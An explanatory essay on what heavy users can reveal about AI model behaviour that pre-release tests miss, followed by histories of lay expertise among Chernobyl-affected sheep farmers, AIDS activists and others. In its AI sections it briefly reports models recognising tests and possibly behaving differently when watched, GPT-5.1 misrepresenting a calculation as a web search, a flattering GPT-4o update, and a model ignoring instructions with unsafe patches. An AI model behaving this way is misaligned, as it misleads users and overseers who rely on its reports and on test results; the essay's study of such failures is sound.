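# What heavy everyday users can contribute to knowledge about AI model behaviour

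## What heavy users see that tests miss

A large language model is a computer program that follows instructions in ordinary language to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out whole tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each model before releasing it, but some people then use it for hours a day and find failures that the tests missed. They describe these failures on forums, in public bug trackers and through feedback buttons. A heavy user is someone who works or talks with an AI model most days and can compare its behaviour over time, but does not test it for a living. A user report is a user's account of something a model did, sometimes with a transcript, which is the saved record of the conversation and any actions the model took.

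In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, reported that it sometimes changed language partway through an answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of its investigation, includes an example. The model was explaining in English where a program used a particular function. It finished a sentence about demonstration data and carried on in Korean. The Korean made sense and told the developer what else to change after removing the function.

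A report like that shows that the event happened, since the text is there to read, but not how many users it happened to or why. The engineers traced it to a bug in the software that restricts which piece of text the model may produce next, and they put the share of affected sessions below 0.25%. A user might instead have guessed at odd training data or a secret swap to a cheaper model. The engineers had begun investigating because of a vaguer and more common complaint, that Codex had been getting worse for weeks, and for that they found several small problems and no single large one.

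### What the user is talking to

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine a model with the software that runs it. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how likely each possible next piece of text is. The software then picks the next piece partly at random, in proportion to those likelihoods. Engineers call this sampling, and it means the same question can get a good answer in the morning and a poor one in the afternoon even when nothing has changed.

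An AI product has parts besides the model's weights that a developer can change in an afternoon. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and users usually can't see it. Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes to both in spring 2026 that made its coding agent worse. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and settings. In a coding agent, it determines which files the model sees and what happens when a command fails.

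*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a harness can make by running the same model in 35 successive releases of a harness called Qwen Code. The model tried to fix the same 50 software bugs twice in each release, and the share it solved ranged from 23% to 39%. Some of that spread is chance. About one task in eight had a different result on the second run, and by a rough calculation, that much randomness would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about ten percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in how much text the model processed. Between two releases a day apart, that amount rose by 52% per task while the share solved stayed at 26%.

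Harnesses also change often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 12.4 Codex releases a week, compared with fewer than one a week for VS Code, a widely used code editor. Most coding agents install updates automatically or press users to accept them.

Two users comparing notes may have different versions of a model, because in a staged rollout a developer gives a new version to a growing share of users over hours, days or weeks. A service can also switch models within a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that messages on sensitive or emotional topics may go to a different model, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that users had identified a special safety variant among the models receiving such messages. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn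 LLM Systems* (2026) found that letting a second model write only the last turn of a conversation can shift performance in ways that neither model's own test scores predict.

### How developers test, and what gets through

An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model with a defined set of inputs and a way of scoring the outputs, for example 500 programming problems with an automatic check on each solution. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what OpenAI did before updating ChatGPT. The company ran evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and safety. Experienced staff spent time talking with the new model, which they called "vibe checks". For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also attacked the model to find weaknesses (red teaming). Finally, the company ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their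 ratings and habits with everyone else's. Developers also have their own staff use new versions for daily work.

Evaluations depend on someone thinking of the right inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, lists three weaknesses: the tests cover too little, their prompts are unlike ordinary use, and models can often recognise them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests, and only 5.38% of the real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives the same warning about contrived tests.

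Williams and colleagues also tried a remedy, and it weakens the case for relying on users. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by half or more, this method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But the ChatGPT samples left out business customers, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, which account for much of heavy use. A separate trial on coding agents used sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A sample of a million conversations will also probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

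Long sessions are another gap in testing. *TurnWise* (2026) observes that much training and evaluation still relies mainly on single exchanges, although people hold long conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, worked through 30 dialogues of 100 turns each. It lost most of its accuracy long before an automatic measure of consistency fell much, and early on that measure rose. The replies grew more alike and still read well, so a monitor for incoherence would have missed the decline. Tibo reports a related weakness in Codex. When a session grows too long, the harness has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance dropped as these summaries accumulated, and more and more sessions were using them.

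An A/B test puts the model in front of real people doing real work, but it averages results over a short period and favours whatever people like at the time. That is how a flattering update to GPT-4o got through in April 2025. Slow change over weeks is hard to catch with any test that ends at release. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that people's requests also drift over months, and that a model trained on earlier requests does worse as the gap widens.

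Employees should catch some of this when they use the product themselves, provided they have the same setup as customers, but their setup is often different. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees onto the setup outside users had, and Tibo says the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of software on for some people and off for others.

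### Four questions about any report

Arguments over user reports tend to run four questions together:

- Did it happen?
- How often does it happen?
- What caused it?
- Does it matter?

A heavy user is well placed to say whether something happened on a particular occasion, because they were there, and others can check the transcript if there is one. A claim such as "It has got worse since last month" is harder to trust because it compares the model with a memory. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose within the same voters,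 so newcomers cannot explain all of the increase. The data contain no prompt text, and harder questions could account for some of the increase despite the study's controls. Most of these voters were probably not heavy users. Even so, a user's sincere feeling that a model has got worse is weak evidence that it has.

A single user knows least about how often a fault occurs. Suppose a fault occurs at random in one session out of 400, the upper limit that OpenAI gave for the language switching. Someone who opens twenty sessions a working day would meet it about once a month, while someone who opens one a week would wait nearly eight years. That is why heavy users find rare faults, and also why neither person can tell from experience how common the fault is. Working that out requires the total number of uses that the reports came from, which usually only the developer has. Rates can also change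 while a model is in use, so a bad fortnight does not imply a new model. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

Users mostly guess at causes. In early 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported scraps of Chinese lottery advertising in the middle of Codex's work in the thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* Other users posted logs showing the same thing. They proposed polluted training data, a security breach and secret tests of advertising, and the text was consistent with all three. OpenAI's support staff asked for request identifiers, which would let engineers look up the individual cases. A later thread, *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese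 text*, describes similar text appearing after scheduled tasks, and the replies again offered only hypotheses. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that people who use coding agents tend to blame the model when quality falls after a harness update.

johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a counterexample, in which one user found a fault that OpenAI's investigation had missed. From 1 October 2025 the Codex harness deleted settings that other programs use to find their fast mathematical libraries. Nothing crashed, but on some machines the programs that Codex launched fell back on slower methods, and one benchmark took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. The user published the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. But this user could read the harness's source code and run experiments on their own computer. Nobody outside the company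 can do that with a closed model's weights or the servers that run it. So users are badly placed to find causes mainly because they lack access, and a skilled user who has access can do better than the developer.

The user is often the one who can judge whether a failure matters. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that the harm in an answer depends on who asked and what they will do with it. They draw on earlier research in which ordinary users found failures that experts had overlooked. The Korean paragraph is a curiosity to an engineer, but a developer who cannot read Korean loses the advice in it. Users judge less reliably when the failure is pleasant, as flattery is, or when it harms someone else.

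This account of who knows what is a hypothesis. It predicts that users' descriptions of a model's behaviour will prove accurate more often than their explanations of it or their estimates of how often it occurs. Repeated cases in which users named the right cause but misdescribed what happened would count against it.

### Who counts as a heavy user

Hired red teamers may spend as many hours with a model as heavy users do, but they choose their inputs to make it fail. Their results show what a model can do under attack, but little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Deliberately searching for failures is also hard for people without training. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, 71 people tried to get harmful answers from a shopping assistant, and without AI help only 4.0% of their attempts succeeded on average.

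A casual user can report a single failure as well as anyone, but has little to compare it with. Other people, such as job applicants whose CVs a model ranks, never use the model but are affected by its output. Heavy users cannot speak for these people, who have no transcript and may not know that a model was involved, but may understand the harm better than the person using it.

Long experience doesn't give users a fixed point of comparison either, because changes in how they work can worsen the results they get from the same model. Tibo found that Codex users were connecting more and more outside tools to it over time, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups.

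### Three kinds of claim

A regression is a fall in quality after a change to a model or to the software around it. To check for one, somebody has to run the old and new versions on the same tasks. The average result can hide what a particular user lost. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents answered a search. Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right. The upgrade was better overall, but someone whose work fell in that 6.7% would have been right to complain.

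Checking a claim that a model deceived its user, for instance about work it had done, requires comparing what the model told the user with what it did. A habit that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" first appeared in GPT-5.1, which did sums with its web browsing tool and behaved as though it had run a search. The answer alone can look normal, so the record of the model's actions is essential. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations; they had predicted 1.7. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's users or developers did not give it. It is a stronger charge than deception, and a false statement is not enough to establish it.

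A quirk is a recurring model behaviour that nobody intended, whether or not it is harmful. Heavy users can check whether it recurs for other people and with other prompts, and which versions have it. One person in the lottery thread reran the same task on an older Codex model and saw no Chinese. This was a useful start, but because sampling is random, one such run is only weak evidence that the older model lacks the quirk.

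Users can seldom tell what kind of fault they are reporting. The switch into Korean looked like a quirk of the model but was a fault in the software around it. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a regular user complained that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become hard to control, and found that GPT-5.5 behaved properly on the same project. The user suggested a regression, a routing problem or some other change in behaviour, but added, "I cannot know what exactly happened". Running the same requests through both models would show which is better now, but finding out whether GPT-5.4 itself had changed that week would require output saved beforehand.

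## How farmers and patients corrected the experts

People who can describe a fault in an AI model, but cannot look inside the company to find its cause, depend on experts who may not listen. Sheep farmers in England and people with AIDS in the United States were in a similar position in the 1980s, and sociologists have studied both groups closely. Such people have lay expertise, which is knowledge gained by experience and self-teaching, without formal credentials in the field. Both groups said the experts' plans contained mistakes, and they were right on several points. British officials mostly ignored the farmers, at least for the first few years, while American officials eventually gave the patients' representatives seats on their committees.

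### A three-week ban

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. A week later thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Britain. Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hills of north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). Scotland followed a few days later. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* give a UK total of about 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep.

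Farmers could bear a three-week ban on sales because few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. The sociologist Brian Wynne makes this point in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the best-known study of the episode. The study draws on more than 50 interviews with farmers, their wives, officials and scientists.

The forecast's arithmetic was sound. Sheep excrete caesium, so the level in an animal that eats no more of it halves at regular intervals. Nisbet gives this interval as about 12 days for lambs, and Wynne (2004), in *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?*, the Spanish translation of a 1996 chapter, gives 20 days for sheep. Even at the slower rate, a lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would drop below the limit in 12 days, and one with 2,000 would reach it in 20.

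All of this depended on the lamb eating no more caesium, which in turn depended on the soil. The fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the roots took it up and the sheep kept eating it with the new grass. If caesium has a 20-day half-life in an animal, the animal loses about 3.4% of it a day, so grass that supplies that much each day keeps the level constant. Scientists had expected a single dose, because they thought rain would wash the caesium off the grass and into the ground, where it would stay. That happens in the clay soils they had studied, where caesium binds to the clay and plant roots cannot take it up. According to Wynne, scientists had studied the peat before, but for erosion and how deep substances sink, not for whether caesium could move through it chemically.

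On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. From August farmers could sell contaminated sheep if they marked them with paint, but nobody could slaughter the animals until they passed a later test.

Officials remained reluctant to say how long the restrictions would last. In February 1988 a peer asked about a warning from a landowners' group in North Wales that they might be necessary for 30 years. Baroness Trumpington, a junior agriculture minister, replied that there was no evidence to justify this (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1988). She added that the group's claim about how caesium leaves the soil rested on an American study of silt loam, which had no bearing on British peat. Her objection was fair, but the ministry had made the same kind of mistake with clay. Hansard's *Post-Chernobyl restrictions* shows that a minister who was asked for an estimate in April 1989 gave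 none.

The number of restricted farms in England and Wales fell by around 90% by August 1990, but by only another 4% over the next ten years. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, nearly 26 years after the three-week ban began. The landowners' estimate had been much closer than the ministry's, though partly by luck, because controls ended when they did only after the Food Standards Agency changed its test. The agency stopped checking whether each sheep was under 1,000 becquerels and instead calculated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb, which was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year against a limit of 1. The restrictions might have been shorter if it had made this change earlier, and they could have gone on longer under the old test.

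### What the farmers knew

Scientists, not the farmers, found the soil mistake, when they looked for the reason that readings from the sheep stayed high. Nothing in Wynne's accounts suggests that anyone on the farms knew how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known all along and had warned the government, whose advisers thought like physicists and ignored them. Wynne calls the question of who knew what "extremely complex" and does not settle it.

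The farmers did know about grass. Officials advised them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pasture, until the caesium fell. This was sound advice on radiological grounds. Howard and Beresford (1989), in *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*, found that caesium in the sheep on a west Cumbrian farm declined once they came down to enclosed fields. But a hill farm has very little valley grass, and one farmer said that a whole flock would reduce it to "a desert in days". The damage would carry over into the next year's breeding. One official suggested imported feed, such as straw, which the farmers said no sheep would eat.

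The timing of sales also mattered. A farmer who sells twenty fat lambs frees grass for the next twenty, which then fatten faster. Nisbet, drawing on a 1989 paper by Wynne, lists the factors in the decision to sell: market prices, the growth of the other lambs, the state of the pasture, disease, the condition of the ewes and the farmer's need for cash. Officials advised farmers simply to wait. Some farmers who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

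They also knew how much the land varied. Official figures often gave several farms, or an entire valley, a single value, while farmers could point to differences in weather and management within one farm. One complained that the officials "think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Because farmers held the animals during testing, they saw how rough the measurements were. One described testing 500 sheep between half past ten and about six, which is less than a minute each. On another day 13 or 14 sheep failed, and when the tester measured those again, only three did. Retesting only the failures makes the results look better than they are, because a sheep that wrongly passes the first time is not measured again. The errors do not seem to have put consumers at risk, however. Nisbet reports that in 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas at slaughterhouses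 and found none over the limit.

The most quoted example is a field trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on hillside plots, left some plots untreated, fenced sheep into each plot and tested the sheep at intervals. The farmers said this was useless because fell sheep usually roam open hills and "waste", or lose condition, when fenced in. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

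In a footnote, Wynne acknowledges that the scientists' own paper on the trial recorded the weight loss but suggested that the bentonite might have caused it. Sheep on the untreated plots should also have lost weight if the fencing was to blame, but not if the bentonite was. Wynne doesn't give their weights. It is also unclear whether the scientists heard the farmers' objection. In the 1992 paper, Wynne writes that the farmers "pointed out" the problem, but in the later chapter he writes that they made the comment among themselves. The farmers were probably right that penned sheep are a poor guide to free-roaming ones, but the claim that events vindicated them rests on Wynne's account alone.

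The farmers' record on the source of the caesium was mixed. Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast, had a reactor fire in 1957, when it was called Windscale. The authorities kept much about it secret. The part of Cumbria that stayed under restriction after 1986 was a crescent of hills near the site. Many farmers concluded that the caesium had come from Sellafield and that Chernobyl was a convenient excuse. One had noticed that steam from the cooling towers met the fells just where the readings were highest.

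The scientists answered by measuring two forms of caesium in the fallout. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises with age. It was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and at least ten to one in material from Sellafield. Officials said that the samples plainly matched Chernobyl. But soil holds caesium from a mixture of sources, and working out their shares requires assumptions about each one. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right that the denial was too confident, although they were wrong to think Chernobyl was a pretext. Thirty years of secrecy had given them good reason to doubt officials, but it was not evidence of where the caesium came from.

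### Why officials ignored them

Part of Wynne's explanation is that the scientists recognised knowledge when it came as documents, standard units and predictions, while hill farmers learn their trade by working alongside older farmers, and nobody had written it down. The scientists also spoke with a certainty that the farmers, who deal with weather and markets all year, found hard to believe. The farmers judged scientists by whether their predictions came true, whether anyone admitted a mistake, who employed them and how the same institutions had behaved in the past. Wynne also argues that trust depends on people's sense of who they are. On this view, officials who overlooked the farmers' skill threatened their identity as a skilled community, and this turned them against the advice more than any technical misunderstanding did.

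That may be so, but the interviews took place after the forecast had failed, when anyone would have been angry. A simpler explanation also fits much of the evidence. The ministry had to write one set of rules for nearly 10,000 farms within weeks, and such rules ignore local differences whatever officials think of farmers.

Many of the farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they would not repeat their suspicions to journalists. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," one told the interviewers. Wynne warns against reading such silence as trust. People who depend on an institution may act as though they believe it because they have no practical alternative.

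Officials did listen to farmers about money. The farmers' union won compensation for the lower price of marked sheep and for the time that testing took, and Trumpington told Parliament that the ministry had designed the scheme "in full consultation" with the unions. Relations also improved with scientists who spent time on the farms. Staff of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology lived in the area, talked openly about what they did not know and, according to Nisbet, earned a reputation for being trustworthy. In 1997, eleven years after the ban, radiation experts from a public body outside the ministry met farmers and others to discuss alternatives to testing every sheep. One proposal was a slow-dissolving pill of Prussian blue, a pigment that stops the gut absorbing caesium. The farmers or the other groups rejected many of the proposals, in some cases because treatment might spoil the lamb's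 reputation as a natural product. The testing continued, now with the farmers' agreement.

### What patients objected to

American doctors first reported cases of AIDS, which destroys the immune system, in June 1981. They had no drug against HIV, the virus that causes it, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT in early 1987. In the trial behind that decision, which Margaret Fischl and colleagues reported the same year, 145 patients received AZT and 137 received a placebo, or dummy pill. The organisers stopped the trial early, after 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died. The result was clear, and it also showed patients that they might die if a trial assigned them to the placebo group.

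In autumn 1988 members of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, demonstrated outside Harvard Medical School with chains, blindfolds and fake blood. They handed out a mock course outline in which they asked why AZT took up 90% of research when it was toxic and no cure, and whether people in Harvard's trials were real volunteers. Because of these questions, Steven Epstein (1996) begins *Impure Science*, a sociologist's history of disputes over AIDS research, with this protest. The protesters wanted medical research to continue, but they thought that what Harvard taught as good science was wrong for a fatal disease.

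The activists objected to the rules of the randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the drug. Random choice makes the groups alike apart from luck, so a large difference in outcome must come from the treatment. To make the comparison cleaner, researchers often exclude patients with complications or unusual histories, forbid other medicines and bar patients from joining two trials at once. *AIDS and Objectivity* (1997), Eric Feldman's review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists these three rules as the activists' main targets.

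Each rule could harm people with AIDS. A ban on other medicines could mean going without a drug that prevented pneumonia, and exclusion from a trial often meant no treatment at all. There was also a scientific objection that a trial limited to uncomplicated patients taking a single drug shows only how the drug works in such patients, and few of the people who would later take it fit that description.

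Statisticians already knew of this problem. In 1967, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished trials that ask how a treatment works under ideal conditions from trials that ask which treatment a doctor should choose in practice. Strict rules suit the first kind but can spoil the second. Looser rules make the group of patients more varied, so a trial usually needs more people to detect the same effect.

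### How they became credible

Epstein defines credibility as the ability to win supporters for a claim, to have it accepted as knowledge and to come across as someone who can speak the truth. A degree is one way to gain credibility, but the activists had to find others. Joubert describes four in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, an encyclopedia entry on Epstein's 1995 article of the same name.

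AIDS activists began by learning the language of clinical trials. In Wendel-Hummell and Coulter's *Interview with Steven Epstein*, Epstein remembers activist meetings in San Francisco where speakers explained the phases of a drug trial before discussing what was wrong with AIDS research. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few people, phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternatives in a larger group. Epstein calls the result a hybrid, because the activists combined what they knew from living with HIV with what they had learned from the experts. An argument that a trial's entry criteria would make its results useless was harder for researchers to dismiss than a complaint that the trial was cruel, which they could treat as none of their business.

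The activists also presented themselves as the voice of everyone with HIV. This mattered because a trial cannot run without patients who cooperate. Researchers could not force anyone to enrol or take the pills, and patients who disliked a trial could secretly undermine it. Suppose a fifth of the placebo group secretly obtain the drug, and a fifth of the treated group stop taking it or give it away. The measured difference between the groups then shrinks to 60% of the true one, and the trial needs nearly three times as many people to detect it. A spokesman who could tell researchers which rules patients would follow was therefore giving them information they needed. But these spokesmen may not have represented all patients. In a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Feldman objects that Epstein writes of "the AIDS movement" as if it were one body, when the story is mostly about gay activists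 from a few organisations.

The activists combined arguments about fairness with arguments about method. Most people in the trials were middle-class white men. The activists said this was unfair to everyone else who was ill, and left doctors unsure whether the drugs worked the same way in women or in people with other health problems. An official who was unmoved by the argument about fairness might still have to answer the one about method.

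Finally, the activists took sides in existing scientific disputes. On trial design, they backed the researchers who wanted trials to resemble ordinary treatment. Those researchers gained allies outside the profession, and nobody could dismiss the activists' position as ignorance because qualified scientists held it too.

Meanwhile, over a thousand people demonstrated at the FDA in 1988, and a similar number demonstrated in 1990 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the trials. Buyers' clubs imported unapproved drugs and distributed them to patients. The activists could also build on organisations that the gay and lesbian movement had created before the epidemic. Joubert summarises Epstein as arguing that protest won attention, but that changing the research took people who could talk to scientists in scientific terms. These activists later joined advisory committees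 at the NIH and the FDA, hospital review boards, drug companies' community boards and a national panel that the Clinton administration set up to oversee AIDS research.

### Which rules changed, and at what cost

Federal policy changed in several important ways between 1989 and 1993. Under "parallel track", tried with the drug ddI in 1989 and formally adopted in 1992, people who could not join a trial could get an experimental drug from their own doctors while the trial went on. In December 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs against serious illnesses. This let it approve a drug based on a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as staying alive, as long as the company went on to confirm the benefit. In 1993 Congress required NIH-funded trials to include women and members of minority groups, and the government widened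 its definition of AIDS to cover more of the illnesses that HIV causes in women.

The activists had help in winning these changes. Drug companies and people in the first Bush administration who disliked regulation in general also wanted quicker approval, and women's health groups had campaigned hard for the 1993 law. But activists directly influenced the design of the AIDS trials, and Feldman's review credits them with helping to change the methods and ethical rules of drug testing.

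Faster approval relied heavily on the surrogate marker. For AIDS this was usually the CD4 count, the number of a certain type of immune cell in the blood, which falls as HIV advances. The FDA had approved ddI in 1991 largely because it raised the count. In Concorde, a trial in Britain, Ireland and France, doctors gave 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms either AZT at once or a placebo until they needed treatment. The early group had higher CD4 counts, but the Concorde investigators reported in *The Lancet* in 1994 that 92% of that group were alive after three years, compared with 94% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that a drug could improve the marker for years without helping people to live longer, although it did not test the new rule, because AZT had not reached the market through accelerated approval.

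Activists drew different conclusions from this. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose members were among the best-trained activists, asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs, until a larger trial had shown what it did for patients. Other activists were furious that people who had fought for access now wanted to delay it. The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995. Within two years, combinations that included drugs of this class had sharply reduced deaths from AIDS, so waiting for better evidence might also have led to more deaths.

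The quarrel followed an existing division. The Treatment Action Group consisted of people who had left ACT UP's New York chapter in 1992. In Epstein's account, as Joubert summarises it, activists who had proved their knowledge to the medical establishment became part of it and grew apart from colleagues who had not. To be useful on a committee, activists had to read the papers, accept some of the researchers' standards and give up some demands, each of which made them less like the patients at home. Epstein writes that experts' ways of thinking "significantly encroach upon and transform" those of laypeople who engage with them. The committee members may have asked for larger trials because they now understood why these were necessary, rather than because they had sold out.

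### Being right and being heard

In both cases laypeople were most reliable about things they dealt with constantly and suffered for getting wrong. A farmer who lets a flock strip the valley pasture in August suffers the consequences the next spring. A patient knows whether he would give up his pneumonia drug to stay in a trial, and has a fair idea of what his friends would do. The experts planned around assumptions about these same matters, usually without stating them. They assumed that hill farms had grass to spare, or that people with a fatal disease would take whatever pills a trial assigned them.

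Experience was less useful for questions that required instruments or a comparison between groups. Farmers could not learn from it where the caesium came from, and patients could not learn from it whether a drug worked. In the late 1980s many patients took dextran sulfate, which buyers' clubs imported from Japan, until researchers found in 1989 that the gut absorbs hardly any of it. The activists' arguments about trial design came from study as well as from illness, and can be judged on their logic regardless of who made them.

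Being right did not determine who got a hearing. The farmers were right about valley grass in the summer of 1986, but the advice to hold on to the lambs continued. The activists' case for approving drugs on surrogate markers was weaker than it looked, yet it became federal policy. The most obvious difference is that the activists had more leverage, since trials needed willing patients, while a farmer in the restricted area could not legally sell a lamb for slaughter until the ministry's testers had passed it. The activists also learned to explain what they knew in terms a trial committee could use, whereas few farmers had any reason to learn radioecology. Knowing a trade and being able to discuss it with specialists in another field are different kinds of expertise, as the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later argued.

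Two cases cannot show which of these mattered more, or whether something else did. The activists had years to learn and organise, while the farmers had one summer before their lambs were due at market. The activists also had powerful allies who wanted faster approval for reasons of their own. Still, the farmers' one early success, on compensation, came through a union that knew how to negotiate with a ministry. And if the ecologists Wynne's team interviewed remembered correctly, the government in 1986 also did not listen to people who had the credentials, spoke the scientists' language and were right about the soil.

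## When experience misleads, and who counts as an expert

Some of the farmers and patients drew wrong conclusions from their experience about causes they could not see. So did people who believe electrical devices make them ill, and parents who believed a vaccine had made their children autistic. Most of them were honestly describing something that had happened to them or their children. Researchers have since tested both the device and vaccine explanations on a large scale.

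### People who feel electric fields

Some people get headaches, rashes, poor sleep or trouble concentrating, and find that the symptoms start near mobile phones, computer screens or power lines. They usually call this electromagnetic hypersensitivity, and it can be severe enough to stop them working. The electromagnetic fields from these sources are almost always far weaker than any known to cause physical changes in animals.

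A sufferer usually knows whether the phone is on. So even if the headache repeatedly comes when the phone is on and fades when it is off, the experience cannot separate the effect of the field from the effect of expecting one. A blind provocation study can separate them. Researchers expose a volunteer to a real field on some occasions and a sham one on others, without saying which is which, and the volunteer says whether the field is on, reports symptoms, or does both. In a double-blind study, the staff dealing with the volunteer don't know which field is real either.

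Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely (2005), in *Electromagnetic Hypersensitivity*, collected every experiment they could find, published or not, that tested whether electromagnetic fields cause symptoms in people who report being sensitive to them. Of the 31 experiments, which included 725 such people, 24 found no evidence that the fields were responsible. In one experiment, held under everyday conditions, sufferers correctly judged 29 of 60 exposures and healthy volunteers 30 of 60, as expected from guessing. Across the experiments that reported individual results, 9 of 319 sufferers and 2 of 79 healthy volunteers could reliably tell a real field from a sham.

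The other seven experiments did find something. In the most striking, from 1991, 16 of 100 patients repeatedly had symptoms with certain fields and none with the sham, while no healthy volunteer reacted to either. But the equipment and its operator were in the room with the patients, and the effect disappeared when the same group repeated the test with a screen in between. In another experiment, one of seven people correctly said whether a phone hidden in a bag was on nine times out of nine. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 512, but Rubin and colleagues had results for 125 people in the phone experiments, and the chance that at least one of them would do it by luck is 22%. A third group failed to repeat its own small positive result. Two more results seemed to come from faulty statistics, and the last two contradicted each other, since in one of them the field improved people's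 mood.

A few of the experiments also included sessions in which the volunteers knew that the field was on, and in those sessions they did report feeling it or had more symptoms. This makes it unlikely that the laboratory was unsuitable for detecting symptoms, or that the symptoms came on too slowly to measure. In another study, volunteers' symptoms followed what they believed about the field, whether or not they were right. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm is enough to make a person feel ill. *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')* (2010) updated the review to cover 46 experiments with 1,175 volunteers. It still found no robust evidence that fields caused the symptoms, and it found support for the nocebo effect.

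*The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging*, a dissenting report from 2021, rejects this kind of test because it relies on what patients say they feel, and because other sources of electromagnetic fields may have been present. The first objection is weak, because what patients feel is what needs explaining. The second is weak too, because sufferers say they notice phones and screens in ordinary rooms full of other fields, and many of the experiments controlled for background fields. Rubin and colleagues took two other problems more seriously. Symptoms can last for days and carry over from one session to the next, and most of the experiments were small, so they could have missed a rare person who does react to a field. But most sufferers say that the effect is strong and regular, which should have made it easy to find. In *Electrohypersensitivity*, de Vocht and Röösli (2025)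 still say that evidence for the link has eluded researchers and may not exist.

Sufferers do know things that would improve the tests, such as how long their headaches take to fade, which determines how far apart the sessions should be. *A qualitative approach to experiential knowledge identified in focus groups* describes an attempt to use such knowledge in designing a provocation test.

### What parents saw after the MMR vaccine

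In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a report by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them linked the start of their child's difficulties to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The journal later retracted the report, the *British Medical Journal* called it fraudulent, and in 2010 the medical regulator struck Wakefield off. By then many parents had lost confidence in the vaccine. The philosopher Quassim Cassam reports in *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy* (2021) that British uptake fell below 85% by 2002, and to 71% in some areas, although about 95% is needed to stop measles spreading.

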